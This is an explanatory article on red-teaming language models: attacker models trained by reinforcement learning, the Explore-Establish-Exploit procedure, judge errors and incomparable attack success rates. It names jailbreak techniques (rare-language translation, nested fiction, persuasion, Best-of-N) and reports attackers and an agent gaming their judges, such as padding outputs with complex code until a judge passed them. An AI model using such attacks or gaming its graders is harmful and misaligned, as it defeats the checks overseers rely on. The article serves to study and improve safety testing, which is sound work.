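# Red-teaming language models from scratch: how searches explore for unknown failures and exploit known ones

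## What it means to red-team a language model from scratch

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to learn which inputs make it produce harmful output, ideally before the public finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. A benchmark uses the same fixed set of questions for every model, but a red team can change its questions based on the last answer, so it can look for failures that nobody thought to include in a benchmark.

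The target model is the language model being tested. Testers send it a text prompt, and it returns a response. A failure case is one prompt and response in which the target behaves in an unwanted way. A failure mode is a pattern that many failure cases share. For example, if someone asks a chatbot for its phone number and it gives out the number of a real hospital, as one chatbot did in 2022, that exchange is a failure case. If the chatbot does the same for hundreds of differently worded requests, that tendency is a failure mode. Developers mostly want to fix failure modes, since fixing a single failure case helps very little.

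Red-teaming also needs a judge to decide which responses count as failures. The judge can be a person reading transcripts, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as offensive and inoffensive), or another language model following written instructions. The share of attempts that the judge counts as failures is the attack success rate, the field's usual score. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported this rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model doing the judging, and 23 gave none. An attack success rate therefore always depends on someone's idea of harm, and often not that of the people reporting the rate.

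### From human testers to attacker models

People did this work first, and not always for the developer. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Companies then began hiring people to provoke their models in the same way.

The best-known early record of such work is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and make it behave badly, which produced 38,961 attacks. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible responses, and at the end of the conversation rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers let the workers decide what counted as "harmful". As a result, reviewers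 who later rated a sample of the attacks often disagreed. Their Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

The same data show where people look for failures when nobody directs them. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 workers. Some of them reused one fill-in-the-blank request for insults, changing only the target group, which made sense because they were paid per task. The researchers found no attacks that tried to get malicious code out of the assistant, although its training data included Python. In informal testing, they also succeeded by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the dataset. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the space of possible harms is "unknown and unbounded".

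Automated red-teaming is a few months older than that dataset. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind replaced the human tester with an attacker model, a language model that writes prompts meant to make the target fail. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Their judge was a smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive replies, using conversations from an earlier project in which people had provoked chatbots by hand. They gave the attacker only the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and let it continue the list until they had 500,000 different questions. The chatbot answered 3.7% of them offensively, a total of 18,444 failures.

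To look for patterns in the 18,444 exchanges, the researchers grouped the questions into 100 clusters by the similarity of their words and read through them. The failure modes they found included going along with questions that had an unethical premise and turning vulgar when asked about embarrassing moments. One offensive joke that the chatbot told repeatedly occurred 546 times in its training data.

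Questions from an attacker that hasn't been trained for the task are a weak attack, so Perez and colleagues also trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, and the judge estimates the probability r that the response is offensive. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker to make prompts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats. It doesn't require access to the target's internals. The reward was −log(1 − r), which climbs steeply as r approaches 1, from about 0.7 when r is 0.5 to about 4.6 when r is 0.99. Because an attacker rewarded in this way tends to settle on a single high-scoring sentence, the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from its initial word probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the training objective, they gave the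 penalty a weight of α and the reward a weight of 1 − α.

With α at 0.3, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the untrained rate, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". It had found that inviting the chatbot to imagine being invisible drew offensive replies, and it repeated that approach. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied, and about as hard for the chatbot, as the ones human adversaries had written.

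### What goes missing without a detector

Most of these methods depend on the classifier. Without its scores, there is no reward to show the attacker how to improve. The two other ways Perez and colleagues improved their attacker would also fail, because both gave it examples of earlier failures that the classifier had identified. Testers could still use the simplest method, sampling questions at random, but they would have to read half a million replies to find the bad ones.

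Red-teamers often have no detector, and nobody can build one for a failure that nobody has described. A classifier for offensive language will miss dangerous medical advice if it is polite, and Perez and colleagues themselves warned that a flawed classifier can miss whole failure modes. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which named the from-scratch problem, adds that a developer who has a detector could simply filter with it, leaving red-teaming little to contribute. That seems too strong. A filter would have blocked the chatbot's joke, but tracing the joke to 546 copies in the training data took a search and some reading.

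### Three starting points

How much is missing depends on what the testers know when they begin, and here it helps to separate three situations.

In the easiest case, the testers have *a known behaviour and a detector for it*, and don't know only which prompts bring the behaviour out. The offensive replies of 2022 are one example. Another is leaked social security numbers, which a few lines of pattern-matching code can spot.

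Often the testers have *a behaviour described only in words*. They may want to find obvious falsehoods or advice that would hurt a patient, for example, but have no program that recognises either. They must turn the description into a judge, and they may only learn how the description should have been worded after seeing the target's outputs. A popular shortcut is to have a language model judge the outputs using the description, as 35 of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues did. This is quick, but any vagueness in the description carries over to the judge.

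The wording of the instructions also affects what the attacker finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 attacks on five target models, varying only the attacker's instructions. Instructions that named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm led to higher attack success rates than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of it. But the instructions all derived from five templates that differed in several ways at once, so the result for definitions may be due to other features of the templates that contained them. The paper's more general observation that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal is harder to dispute.

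Red-teaming is hardest when testers have no stated behaviour to look for and only suspect that something may be wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for practising this, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not admit to when asked directly. The builders know which behaviour each model has, so they can score an investigator's findings, but real testers have no such answers to check against. *Watch the Weights* (2025) ran a million transcripts through each of several publicly available models, picked out the transcripts that produced the most extreme internal readings, and looked among them for anything odd. The paper acknowledges that this method cannot find a behaviour that never occurs in the transcripts.

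Most published methods start from a behaviour described in words. Feffer and colleagues sorted 190 automated approaches by whether the attacker learns what harm to look for from an explicit statement, from examples or a classifier's feedback, or from both. The largest group uses an explicit statement alone, and no category covers an attacker that gets neither. Casper and colleagues also started from a description, and left for future work the case where the attacker has no prior notion of failure. Seed prompts further constrain methods that generate new prompts from old ones. *AutoRed* (2025) reports that such methods stay close in meaning to the seeds their designers supply.

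Companies' own plans can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 10% for internal open-ended red-teaming. The developer promised to test for "speculative risks", but only within categories it had fixed beforehand.

### Cases or modes: a budget of 200 queries

Every query to the target takes time or money, so testers have to decide which prompts to try next. Exploration means trying prompts whose outcome is uncertain, to find new failure modes. Exploitation means trying prompts similar to those that have already produced failures, to get more failures or stronger ones. The crowdworker with the fill-in-the-blank insult and the attacker that kept returning to invisibility were both exploiting.

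A made-up example shows how much the two can differ. A tester has 200 queries left and knows one family of prompts (one type of request in many wordings) on which the target fails 40% of the time. Another 20 families are untried. Each untried family has a 10% chance of being a weak spot, where the target fails on 20% of queries. The target never fails on the other untried families, and each weak spot is a separate failure mode.

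If the tester exploits, they send all 200 queries to the known family. The expected yield is 200 × 0.4 = 80 failure cases, all examples of the failure mode the tester already knew about.

If the tester explores, each untried family gets 10 queries. On average two of the 20 families are weak spots, and each of those yields 10 × 0.2 = 2 failures, so the tester can expect about 4 failure cases. To count failure modes, one needs the chance that a weak spot shows itself at least once in 10 tries. It stays hidden through all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The expected number of new failure modes is therefore

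20 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^10) ≈ 1.8.

With 200 queries, exploitation finds 80 failing cases but no new failure modes, while exploration finds 4 cases and 1.8 new modes. Exploitation has the higher attack success rate, 40% against 2%, so judging methods by that rate favors those that keep exploiting known failures. This is appropriate for some purposes. A developer needs plenty of examples of a known weakness to train it out of a model, and 200 queries to one family also measure its failure rate to within about seven percentage points. But the 80 cases don't help a developer find out what else is wrong with the model.

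The same question about what to count arises when software chooses the next attack automatically. *RedTWIZ* (2025) treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the textbook problem of dividing a limited number of pulls among several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each attack strategy is one machine, and a successful attack is the payout. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies a similar problem, which is how to choose the next attack from a fixed library when the number of attempts is limited. A planner rewarded for successes explores only while exploring seems likely to bring more successes. Such a reward gives the first case of a new failure mode no more value than the eighty-first case of an old one.

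Exploration also has weaknesses, as the same example shows. There is about a 15% chance that all 200 exploratory queries find nothing, even though the target has two weak spots on average. This is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating an absence of findings as evidence of low risk. If there are enough untried families, spreading the same 200 queries across 40 of them, with 5 queries each, would find about 2.7 new failure modes. But the tester would then have only one or two failure cases for each discovery, which makes the judge's mistakes harder to spot. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. The exploiting tester would get two or three false alarms alongside 80 real failures and could ignore them, while the exploring tester would get about four alongside four real failures and could not yet tell them apart.

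## The Explore, Establish, Exploit procedure and its experiments

A tester who explores finds only a few examples of each new kind of failure, and so depends heavily on the judge. Red-teaming from scratch starts without a judge, so Casper and colleagues proposed building one partway through the search. In the first step, Explore, testers collect a varied sample of the target's ordinary outputs. In the second, Establish, people label those outputs and the testers train a classifier on the labels. In the third, Exploit, an attacker model learns to write prompts that draw responses the classifier classes as failures.

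### Explore: choosing what to read

The Explore step samples far more text from the model than anyone will read, then uses software to pick out a varied subset. Reading all of a large sample would be the simplest way to learn what the model does, but people read slowly and much of the output is alike.

First, the software converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space, with similar texts close together. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups these points. It starts with K provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The testers then draw the same number of outputs from each cluster, regardless of its size.

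Suppose a tester has 10,000 outputs, of which 50 give advice about doses of medicine. A random sample of 500 would contain two or three of them. Suppose the tester instead groups the outputs into 50 clusters and draws 10 from each. If the medical outputs form their own cluster, the sample will contain 10 of them.

When the Explore step clusters 10,000 sampled outputs, 50 medical outputs among them may not form their own cluster. K-means minimises the total squared distance between outputs and their cluster centres, so it can place several centres in one large, diffuse group and leave the medical outputs inside a bigger cluster. Embeddings also tend to reflect subject and style more than truth, so a correct dose and a dangerous one may have similar embeddings. No selection method can find a behaviour that is absent from the 10,000 outputs, and ordinary sampling will probably miss a failure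 that occurs only after an unusual request.

### Establish and Exploit: from labels to a reward

In the Establish step, people read the sample, choose a set of labels and apply them. Casper and colleagues stress the reading as much as the labelling. They cite research showing that people form preferences gradually and in context, and argue that testers may need to see what a model does before they can say what they object to. The testers then train an ensemble of five classifiers on the labels. An ensemble is usually harder to fool than a single classifier, because a text that exploits a flaw in one classifier may not fool the other four.

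The Exploit step trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, as Perez and colleagues had done, but adds a bonus for variety. In outline:

reward = classifiers' confidence that the response is a failure + λ × average distance between the prompts in the batch

A batch is the group of prompts the attacker generates between consecutive adjustments. The distances are between the prompts' embeddings, and λ sets the weight given to variety.

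If every prompt in a batch is identical, the second term is zero. Suppose instead that the attacker rotates evenly among k unrelated prompts, with a distance of 1 between any two different prompts. Two prompts picked at random from a large batch differ with probability 1 − 1/k, so the average distance is 0.5 when k is 2, 0.75 when k is 4 and 0.9 when k is 10. The term therefore rewards using several prompts instead of one, but adds little for going from ten to a hundred. It also compares prompts only within a batch, so it doesn't penalize an attacker for using the same ten in the next batch.

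### Toxic text from GPT-2

The first experiment was more or less a trial run, because it targeted toxic language, for which classifiers already existed. The target model was GPT-2-xl, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019 that continues whatever text it receives. Casper and colleagues sampled 80,000 sentences from it, and fewer than 1% were toxic. After training, the attacker's prompts produced toxic continuations 31% of the time.

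The researchers then removed the variety bonus. The attacker's prompts became strings of the same few everyday words, GPT-2-xl continued them with similar text, and the toxicity rate was 0%.

This mode collapse is odd because the attacker settled on something that never worked, unlike the attacker that kept asking DeepMind's chatbot to imagine being invisible. This probably happened because toxic continuations were so rare at the start. At a rate below 1%, a batch of 50 prompts will more often than not produce no toxic continuations, so the classifiers gave the attacker little signal to learn from, and nothing else in the reward encouraged it to try something new. If that is right, the bonus kept successful prompts varied and also kept the attacker exploring until it had a success to learn from.

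### False statements from GPT-3

The second experiment justifies the phrase "from scratch". The goal was to get text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered in 2022, to make false statements. Researchers had already published datasets of true and false claims, but those claims didn't come from GPT-3, and it was unclear whether a classifier trained on them would work on its output.

Casper and colleagues used the Explore step to choose 20,000 statements by GPT-3 and paid contractors at least $20 an hour to label them. All the contractors were English-speaking adults who had correctly answered six test questions. They were to label a statement true if a typical adult would find it accurate, and false if a typical adult would find it inaccurate, misleading or absurd. A third label, "neither", covered opinions, vague claims, ungrammatical fragments, statements that made no sense without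 their context, and facts that most people wouldn't know. In the resulting dataset, CommonClaim, contractors labeled 60% of the statements true, 22% false and 18% neither.

The researchers added the third label after working with the data. Earlier datasets used only two, but much of what GPT-3 produced fitted neither. For example, the claim that customers enjoy "the new system" can't be judged true or false if the system is never identified. Labellers forced to choose will do so more or less arbitrarily, and a classifier will learn from their arbitrary choices. The researchers concluded that they needed the third label both to describe the data properly and to train a classifier that an attacker couldn't easily game.

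The labels measure common knowledge, which differs from truth. The contractors labelled a statement about camels storing water in their humps as "true", because many people believe it. The statement that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived is correct, but they labelled it "neither". They also labelled a sentence about Halloween in Japan "neither", which the researchers acknowledge as a sign of cultural bias. The labels also don't measure lying. An earlier abstract of the paper referred to eliciting "dishonest" statements, and the final one uses "false", which better describes what the contractors judged.

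The annotators agreed on 60.5% of the statements. If each of them used the three labels in roughly the proportions of the final dataset, two people labelling at random would agree about 44% of the time (0.60² + 0.22² + 0.18²). The resulting kappa is about 0.29, close to the 0.32 that the reviewers of Anthropic's crowdsourced attacks reached on their five-point scale. People disagreed about as much over whether a sentence is commonly known to be false as over how harmful a conversation is.

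The researchers trained their five classifiers on these labels. The classifiers classed 30% of GPT-3's ordinary statements as false. After the Exploit step, they classed an average of 74% of the responses to the attacker's prompts as false. The prompts were often garbled, and most concerned Republicans, Democrats, Russia or Barack Obama. GPT-3's continuations read like scraps of political misinformation. When the researchers dropped the variety bonus, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

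### The same attack on other classifiers

To test whether labelling GPT-3's own output had been worth the effort, Casper and colleagues repeated the attack with classifiers trained on CREAK, an older dataset of about 13,000 true and false claims that crowdworkers wrote about particular people, places and things. They also tried labelling CommonClaim more cheaply by having the 2023 version of ChatGPT apply the three labels to the same 20,000 statements.

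| Source of the labels | Ordinary outputs classified as false | Outputs under attack classified as false | What the outputs under attack were like |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on GPT-3's statements | 30% | 74% | Garbled political claims |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Abusive and violent text, neither true nor false |
| ChatGPT, on GPT-3's statements | 17% | 76% | Abusive text, or nonsense resembling computer code |

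The version with human labels ranks last by attack success rate. CREAK has the highest final rate, and the ChatGPT version has the largest rise. But the researchers found that the outputs in those two cases had no apparent tendency to be false. The attacker had found texts that the classifiers misjudged, and the researchers could tell this apart from success only by reading the outputs.

The CREAK comparison is often more striking, but it is weak evidence about the cause. CREAK differs from CommonClaim in who wrote the statements, what they are about, how many labels there are and whether the labels record facts or common knowledge, and any of these could have made the difference. The ChatGPT comparison is stronger evidence because only the labeller changed, not the statements or the set of labels. It also shows that a "neither" label and the use of the target's own outputs aren't enough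 to prevent this kind of gaming.

ChatGPT agreed with the human labels on 54% of the statements, compared with the 60.5% on which the annotators agreed. It was less reliable on the "false" label, which mattered most because the attacker was rewarded for finding false statements. ChatGPT labelled only about a quarter of the statements that people had labelled false as false, and more than half of the statements it labelled false were ones people had labelled true or neither. An attacker rewarded according to ChatGPT's labels was therefore looking for something quite different from what people meant by "false".

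Casper and colleagues conclude that human labels were key. That seems right for these classifiers, though the evidence is thin. The examples for each classifier come from only two runs, and one ChatGPT run ended in abuse while the other ended in pseudo-code, so the outcome evidently depends partly on luck. How well ChatGPT labeled the statements in 2023 is also a poor guide to how well a current model would label them.

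### How much the 74% means

The classifiers trained on human labels weren't accurate. On statements held out for validation, they correctly labeled 90% of the true statements, 44% of the false and 19% of the "neither". Casper and colleagues argue that the classifiers only have to provide a suitable reward signal and don't need to be accurate.

This reply has some merit, because an attacker doesn't need a correct verdict on every response, only scores that tend to rise as its responses get closer to the target behaviour. The classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels also did better on their own validation test, with 63% on false statements and 58% on "neither", yet they led the attacker to produce nonsense. So validation accuracy was a bad predictor of which classifier would work as a reward signal. But this is a problem for the reply too, because if testers can't use accuracy to judge whether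 a reward signal is suitable, they will find out only after the attack, by reading what it produced.

Even if a weak classifier can guide a search, it can't measure the search's success. People labelled 22% of the statements in the whole sample false. If the classifiers did as well on that sample as on the validation set, they correctly identified 44% of those statements, or about 10% of the sample. But they classified 30% of the sample as false, so the other 20% must be statements that people had labelled true or neither. By this rough estimate, only about a third of the classifiers' "false" labels on ordinary output matched the human label.

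Most of the mistakes must have come from the "neither" group. The classifiers got only a tenth of the true statements wrong, so those errors can make up at most 6% of the sample, and misclassified "neither" statements must make up at least 14%. The classifiers therefore treated most vague, fragmentary or unfamiliar statements as false.

This matters because the attacker's prompts often elicited fragments. Several of the published examples break off or become incoherent, and the contractors were instructed to label ungrammatical statements "neither". Much of the 74% may therefore be text that a person would not have labeled false.

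The move into politics raises a similar doubt. Among the CommonClaim statements labelled false, none mentioned Republicans, and only one each mentioned Democrats, Obama, and Russia in connection with politics. Casper and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the classifiers had learned from other subjects that GPT-3's political statements were frequently false. But the classifiers could equally have had almost no relevant evidence, and their confidence about politics could have been an accident. Several of the examples resemble familiar political falsehoods, which gives the first explanation some support. The score can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it comes from the classifiers that the attacker had trained against. A better test would have people label a random sample of the attacked outputs, mixed with ordinary ones, without knowing which were which.

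The search also didn't turn up any kind of failure that the researchers hadn't named in advance. By reading the outputs, they learned what to count as false, and the attack suggested a subject on which GPT-3 might be prone to falsehood.

### Would a filter have done the job?

Casper and colleagues argue that a developer with a detector could simply use it to delete offending text from the training data or block it in the model's outputs.

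For output filters, this works only if the filter catches nearly everything, and filters vary widely in how much they catch. Wan and colleagues tested several ready-made filters on 1,040 responses to attacks on two Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the responses harmful. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed only 3 of the 48 and raised 20 false alarms. OpenAI's moderation service missed 35 and raised 45 false alarms. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its misses were responses to requests for misinformation. A toxicity classifier caught none of the 48, because most of them gave harmful instructions without any toxic wording. A developer using Llama Guard 3 might find the argument tempting, but one who relied on it with either of the other two filters would be badly misled.

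Filters that screen requests can also be weakest on the harmful requests a model would answer, which is where they are most needed. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors and found that each caught these requests less often than the harmful ones the model refused.

A developer who relies on a filter therefore needs to know how it fails, and red-teaming is a way to find out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on successive versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions. Against an older system, the attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in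 695,000 queries, and what they learned led the developers to redesign it. Against the newest system, they found one in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. This result is encouraging but not conclusive. At the older system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Casper later co-led a test of the other half of the argument, filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on biology relevant to weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew little about the subject and strongly resisted learning it, even when trained on it for up to 10,000 further steps. The argument is strongest in cases like this, where removing the text also removes the capability. But O'Brien and colleagues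 conclude that such filtering appears insufficient against tendencies such as producing toxic text, which was the behaviour in the GPT-2 experiment. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model picks up from a small share of its documents, and fails for behaviour that needs no such knowledge. It is probably insufficient against falsehood too, since a model can assemble a false sentence from parts that are all true.

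The filtering argument also poses a problem for the procedure it is meant to support. Once the Establish step has produced a classifier, testers could, by the same reasoning, filter with it and skip the Exploit step. The experiments suggest why that would be a mistake. The classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels did reasonably well in validation and labeled a believable 17% of ordinary outputs as false, but only an attack revealed that they also labeled pseudo-code as false. Such an attack tests a filter only for false alarms, because it rewards outputs that the classifier flags. Testers also have to search for harmful outputs that the filter lets through, as Anthropic's red-teamers did.

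So the argument holds only when a developer has a reliable detector for a well-defined failure and controls everything the model outputs. Few of the failures that worry developers meet these conditions. When one does, counting how often the detector fires under attack will teach the developer little.

### What has outlasted the models

GPT-2-xl and text-davinci-002 are obsolete, and their failure rates are no guide to those of current models. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3 experiment on its original target, because OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 on January 4, 2024. The experiment's dataset, CommonClaim, is still in use. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) used a version of it to study how models represent truth internally. That version has 4,450 statements, half true and half false, and omits the "neither" label, which the original researchers took care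 to justify.

Later work mainly used the variety bonus as a baseline to improve on. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) did so, although it describes the bonus as rewarding varied responses, whereas Casper and colleagues rewarded varied prompts.

The division into three steps is the lasting part of the procedure. It separates questions that earlier work had combined: what the model does, which of its behaviors are failures, and how to elicit those failures. Testers can also replace one step without changing the others. The researchers treated K-means and reinforcement learning as two options among many, and a tester today could use a stronger language model or a different search method in any of the steps.

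The procedure's main weakness is that its steps run once, in a fixed order. The labellers see only ordinary outputs, so the classifiers are trained only on those. The attacker then pushes the target towards unusual outputs, which the classifiers have little basis for judging, as happened with politics. One remedy is to label some of the outputs the attack finds, retrain the classifiers and attack again. The definition of failure would then change during the search.

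## Deciding what counts as a failure while the search is running

Testers who relabel outputs during an attack can keep improving their definition of failure. But an attacker may send thousands of prompts between human readings, and every response needs a score. Software nearly always does this scoring, and its mistakes influence which prompts the attacker tries next.

### Four kinds of judge

*A classifier trained on fresh human labels*, like the ones Casper and colleagues built, needs people to label a sample of outputs first. It can learn to detect failures that people recognise but can't define, but it makes most of its errors on text unlike that sample.

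*A language model following a written rubric* needs only a description. StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric, asks whether the response refuses the request, then how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula that combines the answers:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are the ratings for specificity and convincingness. A refusal scores 0 and a fully specific, fully convincing answer scores 1. But a specific, convincing answer can still be wrong, so a high score doesn't show that harmful instructions would work.

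*A reward model for one principle* scores how likely a response is to break a single stated rule. Jev, a commercial model that Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, gives the probability that a response meaningfully helps cause harm. Testers have to choose the principle beforehand and need a model that can score it. The graded score shows an attacker which of two failed attempts came closer, but it misses any failure the principle doesn't cover.

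*A check against a verifiable answer* uses a short program to compare the model's response with a known right answer, or with the exact text that the model must not reveal. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) used such a check to detect leaks of hidden instructions when red-teaming the guardrails of financial-services models. This kind of check can miss a leak that the model has reworded, and it can't detect failures that have no single right answer, such as cruelty. An exact check can also test the wrong thing. For example, keyword matching counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the response is gibberish.

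*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges on the same human-labelled responses. On a set of 400 that included refusals, a trained classifier agreed with the human labels on 88.3%, the StrongREJECT rubric on 89.5%, and JADES, a rubric that splits each request into weighted sub-questions, on 92.3%. On 330 responses with the refusals removed, a judge asked for a single overall verdict was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes.

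### When most alarms are false

How much testers can trust a judge's flag depends on how common failures are. Suppose 1% of a target's 10,000 responses are failures. The judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other responses.

| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless responses | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 288 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged responses, about 31%, are real failures. This share is the judge's precision, and it is low even though the judge is right about 98% of all responses. To reach a precision of 90%, the judge would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless responses. The same judge would have a precision of 98% on a test set in which half the responses are failures, so a good result on such a set is weak evidence of how the judge will do when failures are rare.

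Accuracy is a poor summary of a judge, because if 1% of responses were failures, a judge that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined checks on wording, meaning and behaviour, and reported 89% detection accuracy. The 47 failures they validated are better evidence that their search worked.

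### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

The 2% in the example is an average, and its effect depends on how the errors are spread across prompts. Suppose the responses come from 50 equally large families of prompts. In one family the target fails half the time, which accounts for the entire 1% failure rate. In another it never fails, but the judge flags every response, which accounts for all the false alarms. A tester who samples all 50 families equally gets a precision of about 31%. An attacker rewarded by the judge scores 45% in the first family and 100% in the second, so it will move to the second and precision will fall to zero.

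Repeated attempts can also inflate the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, an attack that never succeeds will appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests when it gets 50 tries at each.

The largest recent audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), suggests that this happens in practice. It ran five attacks on four open-weight models and used a version of StrongREJECT to pick out responses that looked harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these responses and found only 1,437, about 22%, harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. In the case the paper highlights, Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered copies of each request, had the highest success rate of the attacks, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

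The comparison with a coin flip comes from the audit, where people labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged. The sample therefore had few easy refusals, and every harmless response in it was one the judge had wrongly flagged. Mu's figures of around 90% come from a set that included refusals, so the two results don't conflict. But a search that keeps only flagged responses gives its testers a sample much like the audit's.

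The audit recommends collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 31%, eight flagged responses would have a 95% chance of including at least one real failure if the judge's errors were independent. The errors aren't independent in the 50-family example, where eight responses from the wrong family would all be false alarms.

Liu and colleagues found a subtler error in a current system. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 judging whether the target had broken a chosen policy. They picked out 274 credited successes in which the judge's explanation seemed to describe some other misbehaviour. One of the researchers reviewed all 274 and found that the target had not broken the intended policy in any of them. Because they chose these cases for looking suspicious, the result doesn't give an overall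 error rate or show that the attacker had learned to exploit the judge. In a search from scratch, an unexpected misbehaviour could even be the most useful find. But it should be recorded as a new failure mode, because rewarding it as a breach of the chosen policy trains the attacker to elicit something other than the intended failure.

Outside red-teaming, models have clearly learned to exploit the judges that score them. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code until the model judging them wrongly passed them. Adding a check on style stopped this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, cites an experiment in which over 94% of a model's outputs turned into the same stock opening phrase because the judge accepted it. The review explains that a systematic false positive is exploitable only if the model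 in training can produce whatever triggers it, and this applies to red-teaming too.

Varying the judge may make such triggers less useful. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained an attacker against many different written rubrics and found no significant reward hacking, whereas its early experiments with one goal and one fixed detector produced more. Presumably, a trick that works on one rubric gets little reward under another. The trained attacker also did better than its untrained version when other detectors scored it, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from exploiting flaws in the training judge.

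### Failures that the judge misses

False alarms appear in the results, where someone can read them. But when the judge misses a failure, the attacker gets no reward for it, so the search isn't steered toward similar prompts.

Lee and colleagues found that all the errors Jev made with high confidence were harmful responses that it passed. On one human-labelled test set, it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The model disagreed with people on 14 of 200 responses, and in 13 of those it passed a response that people considered unsafe.

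A second judge often makes the same mistakes as the first. Lee and colleagues tested two other safety classifiers, which missed 15 and 16 of the 30 cases that Jev had missed. If the errors were independent, the first of these classifiers would have missed only about three. Lee and colleagues also collected 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed during a training run, and none of the language-model judges they tried, including frontier models, caught more than one. Ten is a small sample, but the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found behaviours on which its judges almost unanimously agreed on the wrong answer.

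To find such misses, people have to read unflagged responses. In the base-rate example, 10 failures remain among 9,712 unflagged responses, so a reader would find about one failure per 970 responses.

### Why success rates don't compare

If judges make different mistakes, the attack success rates they produce measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. Four of the attacks show how much the choice of judge matters:

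| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a rare language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refining the prompt with another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Wrapping the request in nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Using persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third, which uses a rubric. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. That supports the rubric judge's low score for translation, but nobody had checked this judge against human labels in this setting. The rubric judge, Qwen3-30B, had also helped write the persuasive prompts that it later scored.

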